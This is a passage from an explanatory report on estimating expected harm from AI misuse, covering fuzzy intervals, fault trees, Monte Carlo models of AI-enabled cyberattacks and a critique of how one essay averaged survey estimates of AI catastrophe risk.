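If the levels of H are sound bounds on probability, the expected value of H is between $0.9 million and $298 million. The average of the midpoints, $150 million, is the middle of this interval. Couso, Miranda and de Cooman reached the same kind of interval differently, by reading the degrees as upper probabilities. They derived bounds on the expectation of a quantity that is both random and fuzzy, and proved that these bounds match the 1987 mean value. *Reasoning with fuzzy and uncertain evidence using epistemic random fuzzy sets* (2022) also obtains lower and upper expectations by averaging over the levels.

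The break-even point of $4 million lies inside the mean interval, [0.9, 298], so the company still can't tell whether to buy the safeguard at $2 million. But the mean interval narrows the range of prices at which the decision is unclear. With only the outer bounds, the company could justify buying at prices under $5,000 and refusing at prices over $500 million. The mean interval changes those limits to about $450,000 and $149 million. At a price of $100,000, for example, the company could justify buying the safeguard using the fuzzy estimate but not using plain interval arithmetic.

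These gains depend on the extension principle's rule of taking the lowest degree. In an overview of possibility theory for Mathware & Soft Computing Magazine, Dubois and Prade note that adding two fuzzy intervals this way uses a joint possibility distribution equal to the minimum of the separate ones. This assumption matters. The company's estimate gives each input at least a 50% chance of lying in its own cut at level 0.5. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three do could be as low as 12.5%, but the extension principle still gives H at least a 50% chance of lying in the corresponding cut.

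If the company believes the inputs are independent, it can find an interval for each input's mean and multiply the three intervals. The expected number of attempts is in [20, 65], the expected success rate is in [0.0055, 0.055] and the expected damage per success is in [5.5, 55], so the expected value of H is in [0.6, 197]. If the company doesn't know how the inputs are related, the upper limit of $298 million still holds, but the lower limit can fall below $0.5 million. In every version, the company still can't tell whether the $2 million safeguard is worth buying.

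The triangular shape is also an assumption, since the staff supplied only three numbers for each input. *Probability-Possibility Transformations, Triangular Fuzzy Sets, and Probabilistic Inequalities* justifies symmetric triangles on the grounds that their cuts contain the confidence intervals of a class of symmetric probability distributions, but the company's triangles are far from symmetric. For inputs that span one or two powers of ten, drawing the sides straight on a logarithmic scale would be just as natural. This keeps the same three numbers for every input but changes the mean interval of H from [0.9, 298] to [0.5, 172].

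Changing the degrees can also change the mean interval even if their order stays the same. If the company squared every degree, 0.5 would become 0.25 and the ranking of values from most to least plausible would not change, but the mean interval would become [1.4, 142]. The company therefore needs a reason for the specific degrees it chose, not only for their order.

### Fault trees and attack trees

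Engineers have used fuzzy quantities most systematically in fault trees, diagrams that show how component failures combine to make a whole system fail. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. The example in *Fuzzy Fault Trees* is a road trip that fails if the phone fails and the car also fails, which happens if either the engine or the battery does. If the phone has a failure probability of 0.8 and the two car parts have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the trip fails with probability

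0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.4)] = 0.368

Now suppose the phone's failure probability is 0.8 with degree 1 or 0.5 with degree 0.7. The trip's failure probability is then 0.368 with degree 1 or 0.23 with degree 0.7. This output is a fuzzy probability, whereas an ordinary fault tree would give only 0.368.

Researchers have studied fuzzy fault trees since the 1980s, but Dang and colleagues complain that earlier work often defined the result loosely and offered no method that was exact, efficient and generally applicable. Their 2025 paper provides such a method. In these fault trees, making a component more likely to fail can never make the system less likely to fail. At any level, the lower end of the output interval therefore comes from the lower ends of all the input intervals, and the upper end comes from the upper ends. An analyst who uses N levels can run any existing fault tree program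 2N times, once for each end of the interval at each level.

This also works when the same event appears in several branches, for example when one power supply serves two subsystems. Calculating such a tree gate by gate gives the wrong answer even with exact probabilities, because it treats the branches as independent. The new method avoids this error because the existing program handles the shared events. Dang and colleagues tested it on 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes each, using ten levels. They gave each basic event a triangle running from 20% below its original probability to 20% above. The calculation took less than three seconds per tree.

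Attack trees have the same structure but describe deliberate attacks. In the bank robbery that opens the 2024 paper, a thief can sneak in (30 minutes) or break in (five minutes) and then needs an hour to open the vault, so the fastest attack takes 65 minutes. If the step times are fuzzy, the minimum time is fuzzy too. The same approach covers costs and other measures. Dang and colleagues found an efficient method for attack trees without shared steps but left the general case open. Fuzzy numbers don't obey all the algebraic rules that the standard method for shared steps depends on.

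The paths to harm that Wisakanto and colleagues break into steps resemble a series of AND gates, so an AI assessor could use the fault tree result in much the same way. The result would make fuzzy estimates quick to calculate, but speed is not the main obstacle to using them in a decision about expected harm. Some engineers avoid a fuzzy output by defuzzifying each expert estimate first and running an ordinary fault tree on the resulting numbers. Dang and colleagues object that this gives no measure of uncertainty for the whole system. The company would be taking the same approach if it multiplied the centroids of its inputs and reported $64 million.

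### Combining ranges from several experts

When experts disagree, even the membership function is uncertain. An interval type-2 fuzzy set represents this uncertainty by giving each value a range of degrees of membership, between a lower and an upper membership function. *An Interval Type-2 Version of Bayes' Theorem* (Rickard, Dembski and Rickards, 2025) uses such sets to update the probability of a hypothesis on new evidence. Bayes' theorem multiplies the hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence.

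In one of their examples, six experts each give a range for all three quantities. Across the group, the prior runs from 0.15 to 0.65, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true from 0.4 to 0.65, and the overall probability of the evidence from 0.35 to 0.8. Combining the highest values of the first two with the lowest value of the third gives 0.65 × 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Rickard and colleagues therefore raise the overall probability of the evidence, at each level where this happens, just enough to keep the answer at or below 1. They call the adjustment conservative because it otherwise keeps the ranges as wide as possible.

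The impossible result is a case of the dependency problem. The overall probability of the evidence already includes the case in which the hypothesis is true, so it can't vary freely while the other two quantities stay fixed. An analyst could avoid the adjustment by asking the experts how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. The overall probability could then be calculated from their answers, and the result could never exceed 1.

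Rickard and colleagues finally reduce the output to a centroid, which is an interval because the membership function is itself uncertain. They call the interval's midpoint the "best scalar reduction". Like the centroid of H, this midpoint is an expected value only if there is a justification for treating the membership degrees as a probability density.

### What experts can supply

The strongest argument for fuzzy methods is that they accept information in the form experts can often give it. Rickard and colleagues say that the best information experts can offer is often a range, and that their method avoids assumptions about the shape of a distribution. They present this as a premise and do not test whether experts give better ranges than distributions. Fakhravar (2020), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment Using Fuzzy Theory*, a student research project in engineering management,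 adds that experts often describe poorly understood risks in words such as "high" or "very low", which fuzzy sets can represent directly. But Fakhravar also reports that studies of fuzzy decision analysis neglect validation, so there is little evidence that the results are accurate.

Lawson argues that forecasters can warn people about a rare event earlier if they say only that it is possible, because that is easier than saying how probable it is. He expects this to be most useful to people who would suffer badly from the event and can tolerate less specific forecasts. He accepts that a possibility is harder to act on immediately than a probability. An early warning about an AI misuse risk might also be valuable, and the company could respond by investigating further. But the company would still need some information about probability to decide whether a $2 million safeguard was worth its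 cost.

Experts may be able to provide that information without choosing a full distribution. Dubois and Prade show how to build a possibility distribution from nested ranges, each with a minimum level of confidence. Suppose an expert is certain that the company's success rate is between 0.001 and 0.1, at least 90% confident that it is between 0.002 and 0.05, and at least 50% confident that it is between 0.005 and 0.02. Values in the innermost range then have degree 1. Those outside it but inside the middle range have degree 0.5, and the remaining values in the widest range have degree 0.1.

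The bounds on the expected success rate follow directly. The innermost range gets a weight of 0.5, the middle one 0.4 and the outermost one 0.1, which are the successive increases in confidence:

lower expectation = 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0034

upper expectation = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04

Using only the expert's ranges and confidence levels, without assuming a triangle, the company can narrow the bounds on the expected success rate from 0.1% and 10% to 0.34% and 4%. If the expert had given only the three ranges, the company would know that some values were more plausible than others, but it could not narrow the original bounds.

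## Propagating probability distributions through an AI risk model

The company can replace its bounds on expected harm with a single figure if it gives every input a probability distribution. A distribution specifies how likely each value is, which intervals leave out and fuzzy intervals only bound. Analysts usually combine the distributions by Monte Carlo propagation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input and calculates the output. SaferAI has used this technique to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks.

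### How Monte Carlo propagation works

The company must first choose a distribution for each input. Its ranges span one or two powers of ten, so suppose it treats each power of ten as equally likely. The success rate p is then as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. This is a log-uniform distribution, which spreads the logarithm of the value evenly over the range. The company also assumes that the inputs are independent, so learning the value of one would not change its estimates of the others. Both assumptions affect the answer, and a later section examines how much.

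The computer then repeats three steps:

1. For each input, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it to a value with the formula a × (b/a)^u, where a and b are the ends of the input's range.
2. It multiplies N, p and D to get one value of H.
3. It stores that value and starts again with new random numbers.

If the random numbers for N, p and D are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, for example, then N is 10 × 10^0.3, or about 20. Here are that draw and two others, with rounded values:

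| Draw | N | p | D, in millions of dollars | H, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.016 | 40 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.0025 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.063 | 63 | 126 |

After many draws, the stored values approximate the distribution of H. Their average is an estimate of H's expected value, and the share above $100 million is an estimate of the probability that H exceeds that amount.

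Three draws are far too few. Their average is $46 million, and another three could easily average $1 million. The typical error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. In this example it is about $4.7 million with 100 draws, $0.5 million with 10,000 and $0.05 million with a million. Extra draws reduce only this sampling error, so even a million draws will give a wrong answer if the company has chosen the wrong distributions.

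### What the distribution adds to the company's decision

This example is simple enough to check by hand. A log-uniform distribution has a density of 1/(x × ln(b/a)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying the density by x and integrating from a to b gives the mean:

mean = (b − a) / ln(b/a)

The means are 39.1 attempts a year, a success rate of 0.0215 and $21.5 million of harm per success. For independent inputs, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so

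expected value of H = 39.1 × 0.0215 × 21.5 ≈ 18.1 million dollars

This is above the break-even point of $4 million, so the company should buy the safeguard. It would prevent an average of $9 million of harm a year for $2 million.

With the bounds alone, the company could not decide whether to buy at any price between $5,000 and $500 million. If it uses the distributions, it should buy below about $9 million and refuse above that. This improvement comes entirely from the decision to treat each power of ten as equally likely and the inputs as independent, since the company has learned nothing new about its attackers.

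The company also has to compare $4 million with the mean of H rather than the median. The median is only $3.2 million, so a company that used it would refuse the safeguard. The mean is much higher because of a few very bad cases. H has only a 4% probability of exceeding $100 million, but those cases contribute 46% of the mean.

A distribution gives the company several things that its ranges could not:

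- A mean, here $18.1 million, which the company can compare directly with the price of a safeguard.
- Exceedance probabilities, which are the chances that a quantity is above a given level. H has a 46% chance of exceeding $4 million and a 29% chance of exceeding $10 million. The bounds allowed each of these probabilities to be anything from 0 to 1.
- An attribution of the uncertainty to the inputs. On a logarithmic scale, p and D each account for 44% of the variance of H and N accounts for 11%, so research on the number of attempts would do the least to narrow the estimate.

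### From expert estimates to distributions

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) applies SaferAI's methodology to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected annual damage worldwide from one kind of attack, in dollars, by multiplying four risk factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The product of the first two factors corresponds to the company's N.

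The team estimated this damage for three levels of AI capability. At the baseline, attackers get no useful help from AI. The "state of the art" level represents the best AI systems of October 2025, and the "saturated" level represents an AI that can solve every task the team used from two cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Cybench and BountyBench. The uplift is the mean damage with AI divided by the mean damage at the baseline.

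Historical data could inform the baseline, but no data connect a benchmark score to real attacks, so the team relied on expert judgement for the rest. They showed experts a benchmark task and asked them to imagine that it was the hardest one an AI could reliably solve. The experts then estimated each risk factor, assuming attackers had full access to that AI. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lay between those two bounds. The experts made their estimates twice, with a group discussion in between.

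Collecting these estimates takes a lot of work. In one model, of ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to estimate ten quantities (mostly separate steps in the attack) at five levels of difficulty, which made 50 sets of estimates per round. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight models, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. A later section examines whether the human experts set their ranges well.

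The team then fitted a distribution to each set of answers. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, a flexible curve that lies between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they used the PERT distribution, a form of the beta that can cover other ranges. If a and b are the ends of the range and m is the most likely value, its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the company's staff estimate the damage per success at between $1 million and $100 million, with a best guess of $10 million. If those bounds are absolute, the PERT mean is (1 + 40 + 100)/6 = $23.5 million. A fuzzy triangle built from the same three numbers puts the mean only between $5.5 million and $55 million. The PERT formula gives a single value in that range because it assumes a particular distribution shape, which the staff did not specify.

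SaferAI treats an expert's bounds as absolute only if the expert is certain of them. The fitting procedure chooses a and b so that the distribution matches the expert's stated confidence. If an expert is 80% sure of a range, the distribution puts about 20% of its probability outside that range. An interval alone omits this confidence, which can differ greatly between two experts who give identical bounds.

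### Combining the factors and the experts

Each model's parts are connected by a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The benchmark scores are at the top, and the risk factors below depend on them. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so experts estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one worked, and the network multiplies these probabilities. The estimates are conditional because an attacker skilled enough to complete the first step is probably also better than average at the second.

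Murray and colleagues considered several alternatives to Bayesian networks in their methodology paper, including methods that work with bounds on probabilities. They noted that these methods represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly and distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, but that the calculations can be demanding. They chose Bayesian networks partly because a network can combine data with expert judgement and update its estimates on new evidence.

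For each draw, the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and samples all the risk factors from that expert's distributions. The result is a mixture distribution, which averages the experts' separate distributions for total damage.

Sampling one expert at a time keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose that two experts each believe a different one of the two earlier cases. One expects 20 attempts, a success rate of 0.01 and $10 million in damage per success, and the other expects 50 attempts, a rate of 0.02 and $20 million. The mixture has the same mean as before, $11 million. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the mean would be 35 × 0.015 × 15 = $7.9 million. Many of the draws would also combine one expert's number of attempts with the other's damage per success, a combination neither expert believes.

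Equal weights still let a single expert greatly influence the mean. If eight experts expected $1 million of damage and a ninth expected $100 million, the mixture's mean would be $12 million, and the ninth expert's estimate would account for 93% of it. A decision-maker who saw only the mean would not know that eight of the nine experts expected far less damage.

SaferAI's output is also easy to misread, because the spread of the results shows only epistemic uncertainty, not how much damage varies from year to year. Each draw fixes one value for every factor and then calculates the expected annual damage. With 20 attempts a year and a success rate of 0.01, for instance, the company would have no successful attack in 82% of years. At $10 million per success, it would lose at least $10 million in each of the other years, even though H is only $2 million. To find the probability of a $10 million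 loss in a given year, an analyst would also have to simulate the outcomes of the attempts within each draw. Murray and colleagues left this step out to keep their models simple. The omission doesn't affect a decision based only on expected harm, because H already averages over chance outcomes.

### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues estimated that AI at the capability level of October 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase relative to the baseline was for phishing by amateurs. Estimated risk was higher still with an AI that saturated both benchmarks. They found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak attackers more than strong ones.

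No single factor explained the increases. The team attributed a share of each increase to each factor, in proportion to the logarithm of that factor's change. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the damage per attack, risk would rise eightfold, and two thirds of the increase would be attributed to damage. The largest contributor differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

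The four factors also contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty. The team measured this by calculating how much the distribution of total risk would change if they learned the value of one factor. Learning any one value left most of the uncertainty in place, so narrowing these estimates would require studying several factors.

In almost every scenario, the distribution of total risk became wider as AI capability rose. This is reasonable, since the saturated level describes systems that did not exist when the estimators judged them. A single "most likely" figure for each level would not show this growing uncertainty.

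In the human experts' results for ransomware against small businesses, the mean lay above the interquartile range (the middle half of the distribution), so more than three quarters of the probability was on values below the mean. The same is true of the company's H, which has a middle half from $0.8 million to $13 million and a mean of $18.1 million. In both cases, a typical value would be a poor substitute for expected harm, which depends on the whole distribution.

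For the same scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates. The human experts' distributions also had heavier tails, meaning more probability on extreme values. These tails grew heavier as capability rose, while the simulated experts' distributions showed no such trend. The team therefore thinks the results for the other eight scenarios may be systematically too low.

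### Why estimated risk fell in two scenarios

Estimated risk went down at the October 2025 level for ransomware against large businesses and for espionage by states. Part of the reason is that the simulated experts argued that AI tools of that time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Small effects compound because the model multiplies its four factors. If each factor fell by 20%, their product would fall by 59%.

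The rest of the drop came from the shape of the distributions. The simulated experts saw the baseline ranges, which were often wide and lopsided, but gave narrower and more symmetric ranges for the world with AI. This lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. A range of 1 to 100 with a best guess of 10 has a PERT mean of 23.5, while a range of 5 to 15 with the same best guess has a mean of 10. An analyst who looked only at the means would conclude that AI had reduced this factor by 57%, even though the experts had only become more confident in the same best guess.

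The same problem could make the increase look too small in the seven scenarios where risk rose. Analysts can check for this by comparing best guesses and range widths as well as means. They should do the same when comparing expected harm with and without a safeguard, because experts may give a narrower range for one case than for the other.

### How far the results can support decisions

Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They consider the results illustrative and more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks need attention first. Comparisons are more robust because some errors cancel. If the team had overestimated the damage from a ransomware attack threefold, both with and without AI, the uplift would still be correct. But when the company compares expected harm with the $2 million price of a safeguard, a threefold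 error in H does not cancel and could reverse its decision.

Some of the simplifications probably make the estimates too high. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, as if every safeguard had failed, and that defenders do not improve their security in response. SaferAI justified these choices by arguing that even the best-protected systems remain vulnerable to determined users and that attackers usually adopt new tools faster than defenders.

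Murray and colleagues' main warning about expected harm, in the methodology paper, is that their approach probably underestimates total risk when harm has a fat tail. A fat tail means that rare events are so severe that they account for much of the average harm. The experts estimate the mean damage per attack and how unsure they are of it. To do this accurately, they would have to allow for disasters that may never have happened, which few people can do by intuition.

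Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 successful attacks did $10 million of harm and the remaining one did $100 billion. The mean would be about $110 million, above the company's upper bound of $100 million. But someone who had studied 300 attacks would have a 74% chance of having seen no $100 billion attack, and might confidently report a mean of $10 million.

The fitted curves don't correct this mistake. The team chose beta and PERT distributions partly because they have a fixed minimum and maximum, which rules out impossible values such as a negative number of attackers. But the maximum also rules out any higher mean damage, however bad the worst attack could be. Running more draws would not help, because the simulation can only draw values that the distributions allow. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately. The company could do this by splitting D into ordinary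 incidents and disasters, and asking experts for the probability and size of a disaster as two further inputs.

### Models published in 2026

SaferAI's method remains central to this small field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which has several SaferAI co-authors, treats it as one of two leading proposals. The other is *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which uses Bayesian networks to estimate whether a threat has crossed a limit that should trigger a specific response, such as a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. It models the wider system of attackers and defenders, including the defensive measures that SaferAI left out, rather than following one attack from start to finish. This extra detail makes the model harder to fill in, because a node that depends on ten yes-or-no factors can need 1,024 separate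 probabilities.

Jackson and colleagues also point out that most current models rely on the assumption that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. SaferAI's models partly avoid this assumption because each step depends on the one before and each draw uses a single expert's estimates. But they leave out, for example, the possibility that easier attacks would attract more attackers.

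SaferAI's "state of the art" results describe AI systems much weaker than today's. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a newer study of cyber risk, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the same basic product as SaferAI: attack volume, success probability and harm per success. They rejected Cybench as their measure of AI capability because the best systems now solve about 93% of its tasks, compared with the 55% that SaferAI used for October 2025. They prefer a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. No AI system released before 2026 had completed it, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts.

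Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative parameter values and report central estimates with sensitivity checks instead of a full distribution. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI does $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They ask whether releasing a highly capable model would push the added damage above a limit of $1 billion a year. With their central values, a developer could stay below that limit only by cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion of damage a year.

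The estimate is proportional to the baseline, so a baseline of $100 billion would still imply about $13 billion of extra damage. Public release exceeds the limit across the whole baseline range, so this conclusion doesn't require assigning probabilities to the baseline. Whether a release restricted to vetted customers would stay under the limit depends on the exact values chosen. However, this test varies only the baseline, and the other inputs are also guesses.

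Anterola and colleagues used the same framework for biological weapons but concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical estimate, so they list the missing evidence instead. The simulation would have produced a mean to the nearest dollar even if they had invented the input distributions.

Future models may also have less data on attacks without AI to use as a baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect such data to become harder to find as criminals come to use AI routinely. Researchers might then be able to measure uplift only through experiments that give AI to some participants and not to others.

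## When the mean is enough and when the spread matters

The company needed only the mean of its distribution for H, $18.1 million, to decide whether to buy the safeguard. Many decisions about expected harm also depend only on the mean, so a wide distribution and a narrow one with the same mean lead to the same choice. A prize-winning essay on AI catastrophe argued that "means are misleading" and that the spread matters at least as much. The essay's headline figure is a poor guide to a one-off decision. But the spread does matter when people face a risk repeatedly, when they can investigate before acting, and when losses are not proportional to harm.

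### One uncertain probability, one choice

Suppose a disaster has an unknown probability q, and a decision-maker has to choose between several options. For a given q, the expected loss under each option is

loss = a + b × q

Here a is what the option costs whatever happens, and b is how much the loss rises with q. The decision-maker doesn't know q and so has to average over its possible values. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and a and b are constants, so

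expected loss = a + b × (mean of q)

The mean is the only feature of q's distribution that affects the result, so two people who agree on the mean will rank the options in the same order, even if their distributions differ in other ways.

For example, suppose an attack has probability q and would do $100 million of harm, and a $2 million safeguard would halve its probability. In millions of dollars, the expected loss is 100q without the safeguard and 50q + 2 with it, so the safeguard is worth buying if the mean of q is above 4%. One estimator is sure that q is 5%. Another thinks 0% and 10% are equally likely. A third gives a 95% chance that the attack is impossible and a 5% chance that it is certain. All three expect to lose $5 million without the safeguard and $4.5 million with it, so all three should buy it.

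The proof requires that the loss be linear in q, that the decision-maker choose once, before learning more about q, and that a and b not vary with q. The last condition fails if, for example, attacks that are more likely to succeed also do more damage. The decision-maker then needs the mean of the product of likelihood and damage, which equals the product of their means plus their covariance (a measure of how much the two rise and fall together). The company avoids this problem by applying the result to H, which is already a product.

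A distribution is therefore useful for this kind of decision only as a way to calculate a mean.

### How one essay got from 18.7% to 1.6%

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) estimates the probability that an out-of-control AI would permanently disempower humanity, assuming that someone invents a sufficiently advanced AI. Bates entered the essay in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the probability at 15% and would have seen 3% as a reason for a major change of direction.

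The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken such a catastrophe into six steps, all of which have to happen. Bates adapted the steps to the contest question and asked people in online communities interested in AI risk how probable each one was, given the steps before it. The average answers of the 42 respondents were:

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% |
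| AI with the intended goals is much harder to build than attractive AI without them | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It gains enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying these averages gives 18.7%. Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox in 2018. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It multiplied the six answers together and repeated the process 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates interpreted these shares as the chances of living in a low-risk or a high-risk world.

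The results are lopsided because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% would leave the product at 1.3%.

The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. Bates converted each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), took their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), and converted the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products was 9.65%.

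### The two-coin objection

Bates also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a critic replied with an example. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased ones, which land heads 99% and 1% of the time. The chance that the chosen coin lands heads is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50%. But the geometric mean of the two probabilities is √(0.99 × 0.01), or 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the probabilities of heads and tails add up to about 20% instead of 100%.

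Bates answered that the essay averaged odds, not probabilities. The geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is even odds, or 50%, but this matches the average probability only because the two coins are equally biased in opposite directions. If they landed heads 1% and 49% of the time, the chance of heads would be 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds would give 9%. A person who relied on the 9% would refuse a bet that won $80 on heads and lost $20 on tails, even though the bet gains $5 on average.

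Bates also argued that there was no principled reason to prefer either average, because each summarizes only part of the full distribution. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe what the respondents think. But the essay treats its results as possible worlds, each with a probability, so the overall probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean. By Bates's own figures, 5% of worlds have a risk of at least 50%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%.

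Bates's main reply was that acting on any single average throws away useful information. In the essay's example, a shop that orders trousers for the average customer, who has 1.97 legs, will sell none. The average misleads the shop because its loss isn't linear in the number of legs. Bates gave a better example in the forum discussion, of a house with an average fire risk of 10% a year. The risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if not, so the owner should find out who did it before buying expensive insurance. That is a good reason to look at the distribution, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right probability for an owner, or a funder, who has to decide without finding out.

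### What caused the fall

The estimate fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because of how the answers were averaged, not because of uncertainty alone. Bates had used the geometric mean of the odds for each question in the survey, which tends to raise averages that are above 50%. With arithmetic means instead, the six averages multiply to about 9.7%. This almost matches the simulation's 9.65%, as expected, because the simulation picked the six answers independently. The rest of the fall came from using the geometric mean of the odds again at the end, which pulled the average down because most of the values were below 50%.

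The simulation also mixed different people's answers within a single draw. SaferAI avoided this by taking all the values in a draw from one expert. Mixing can greatly lower the average when six steps are multiplied. Suppose one respondent gives every step a probability of 10% and another gives every step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation instead picks a respondent separately for each step, the average is (0.545)⁶, or 2.6%. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.65% to about 17.3%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

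A funder who gave every respondent equal weight and had to make a single decision should therefore have used about 17%, more than ten times the headline figure. That figure of 17% comes from 42 volunteers from these communities, who may or may not be a good guide to the risk. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in another contest, though the judges do not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries (Coefficient Giving, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

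### Combining several people's forecasts

Geometric averaging is easier to defend for combining forecasts from several people, but *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against it even there. (Averaging log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.) In its main example, exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every event 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each event one third.

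A commenter suggested scaling up the three results so that they add to 100%. The essay's author objected that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the other two.

Geometric averaging also lets one very low forecast dominate. If one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.1%. If the second expert says 0.0000001% instead, the result falls to about 0.0003%, while the arithmetic mean stays at about 0.5%. If the disaster is serious enough, the possibility that the first expert is right should still affect the decision.

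But the arithmetic mean can also fail badly. Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like an excellent investment.

The best way to combine forecasts depends on how the forecasters reached their numbers. If one of them has the right model and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is correct. If two forecasters start at 50% and each moves to 25% because of independent evidence, the combined probability should be 10%, which is lower than either forecast. One commenter simulated experts who all watched the same evidence accumulate but stopped at different times. Those who had seen more evidence tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds worked better than the arithmetic mean. The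 commenter said it also did better on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

A decision-maker may have good reasons to combine forecasts geometrically. But if the result is still a distribution over possible values of q, the decision-maker should use its arithmetic mean for a one-off choice.

### Why more uncertainty can seem to lower the risk

The MTAIR project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model of AI risk. The modellers started from his original estimate of 5% and gradually widened the distributions for the six steps. The median risk fell to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. It fell slightly only because they had kept each step's median fixed instead of its mean. They concluded that the apparent fall in risk was an illusion for anyone who wanted to know the probability of catastrophe.

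For example, if two steps each have a probability of exactly 50%, the chance that both happen is 25%. If each probability is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other, the chance that both happen is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median falls to 9%, but the mean is still 25%.

Suppose instead that either step alone is enough for disaster. With exact probabilities of 50%, the risk is 75%. With the uncertain probabilities, it is 19%, 91%, 91% or 99%, so the median rises to 91% while the mean stays at 75%. The same uncertainty can therefore make the median look reassuring or alarming, depending on the model. The MTAIR modellers made this point about arguments in which humanity survives only if several things go right.

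For the Fermi paradox, by contrast, the mean is misleading because the question is whether any other civilisation exists, not how many there are on average. Bates quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The expected number is five billion, but the chance that humans are alone is 50%.

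### Repeated exposure

A similar effect occurs when people face the same unknown risk year after year. Suppose that an event has a known 10% chance of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one event in ten years is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Now suppose that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, and that it stays the same for all ten years. The average risk in the first year is still 10%, but the chance of at least one event is

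0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 45%

The expected number of events is one in both cases. With the uncertain risk, the events are concentrated in the worlds where the yearly risk is 20%, so having no events and having several are both more likely. The probability of three or more events rises from 7% to 16%.

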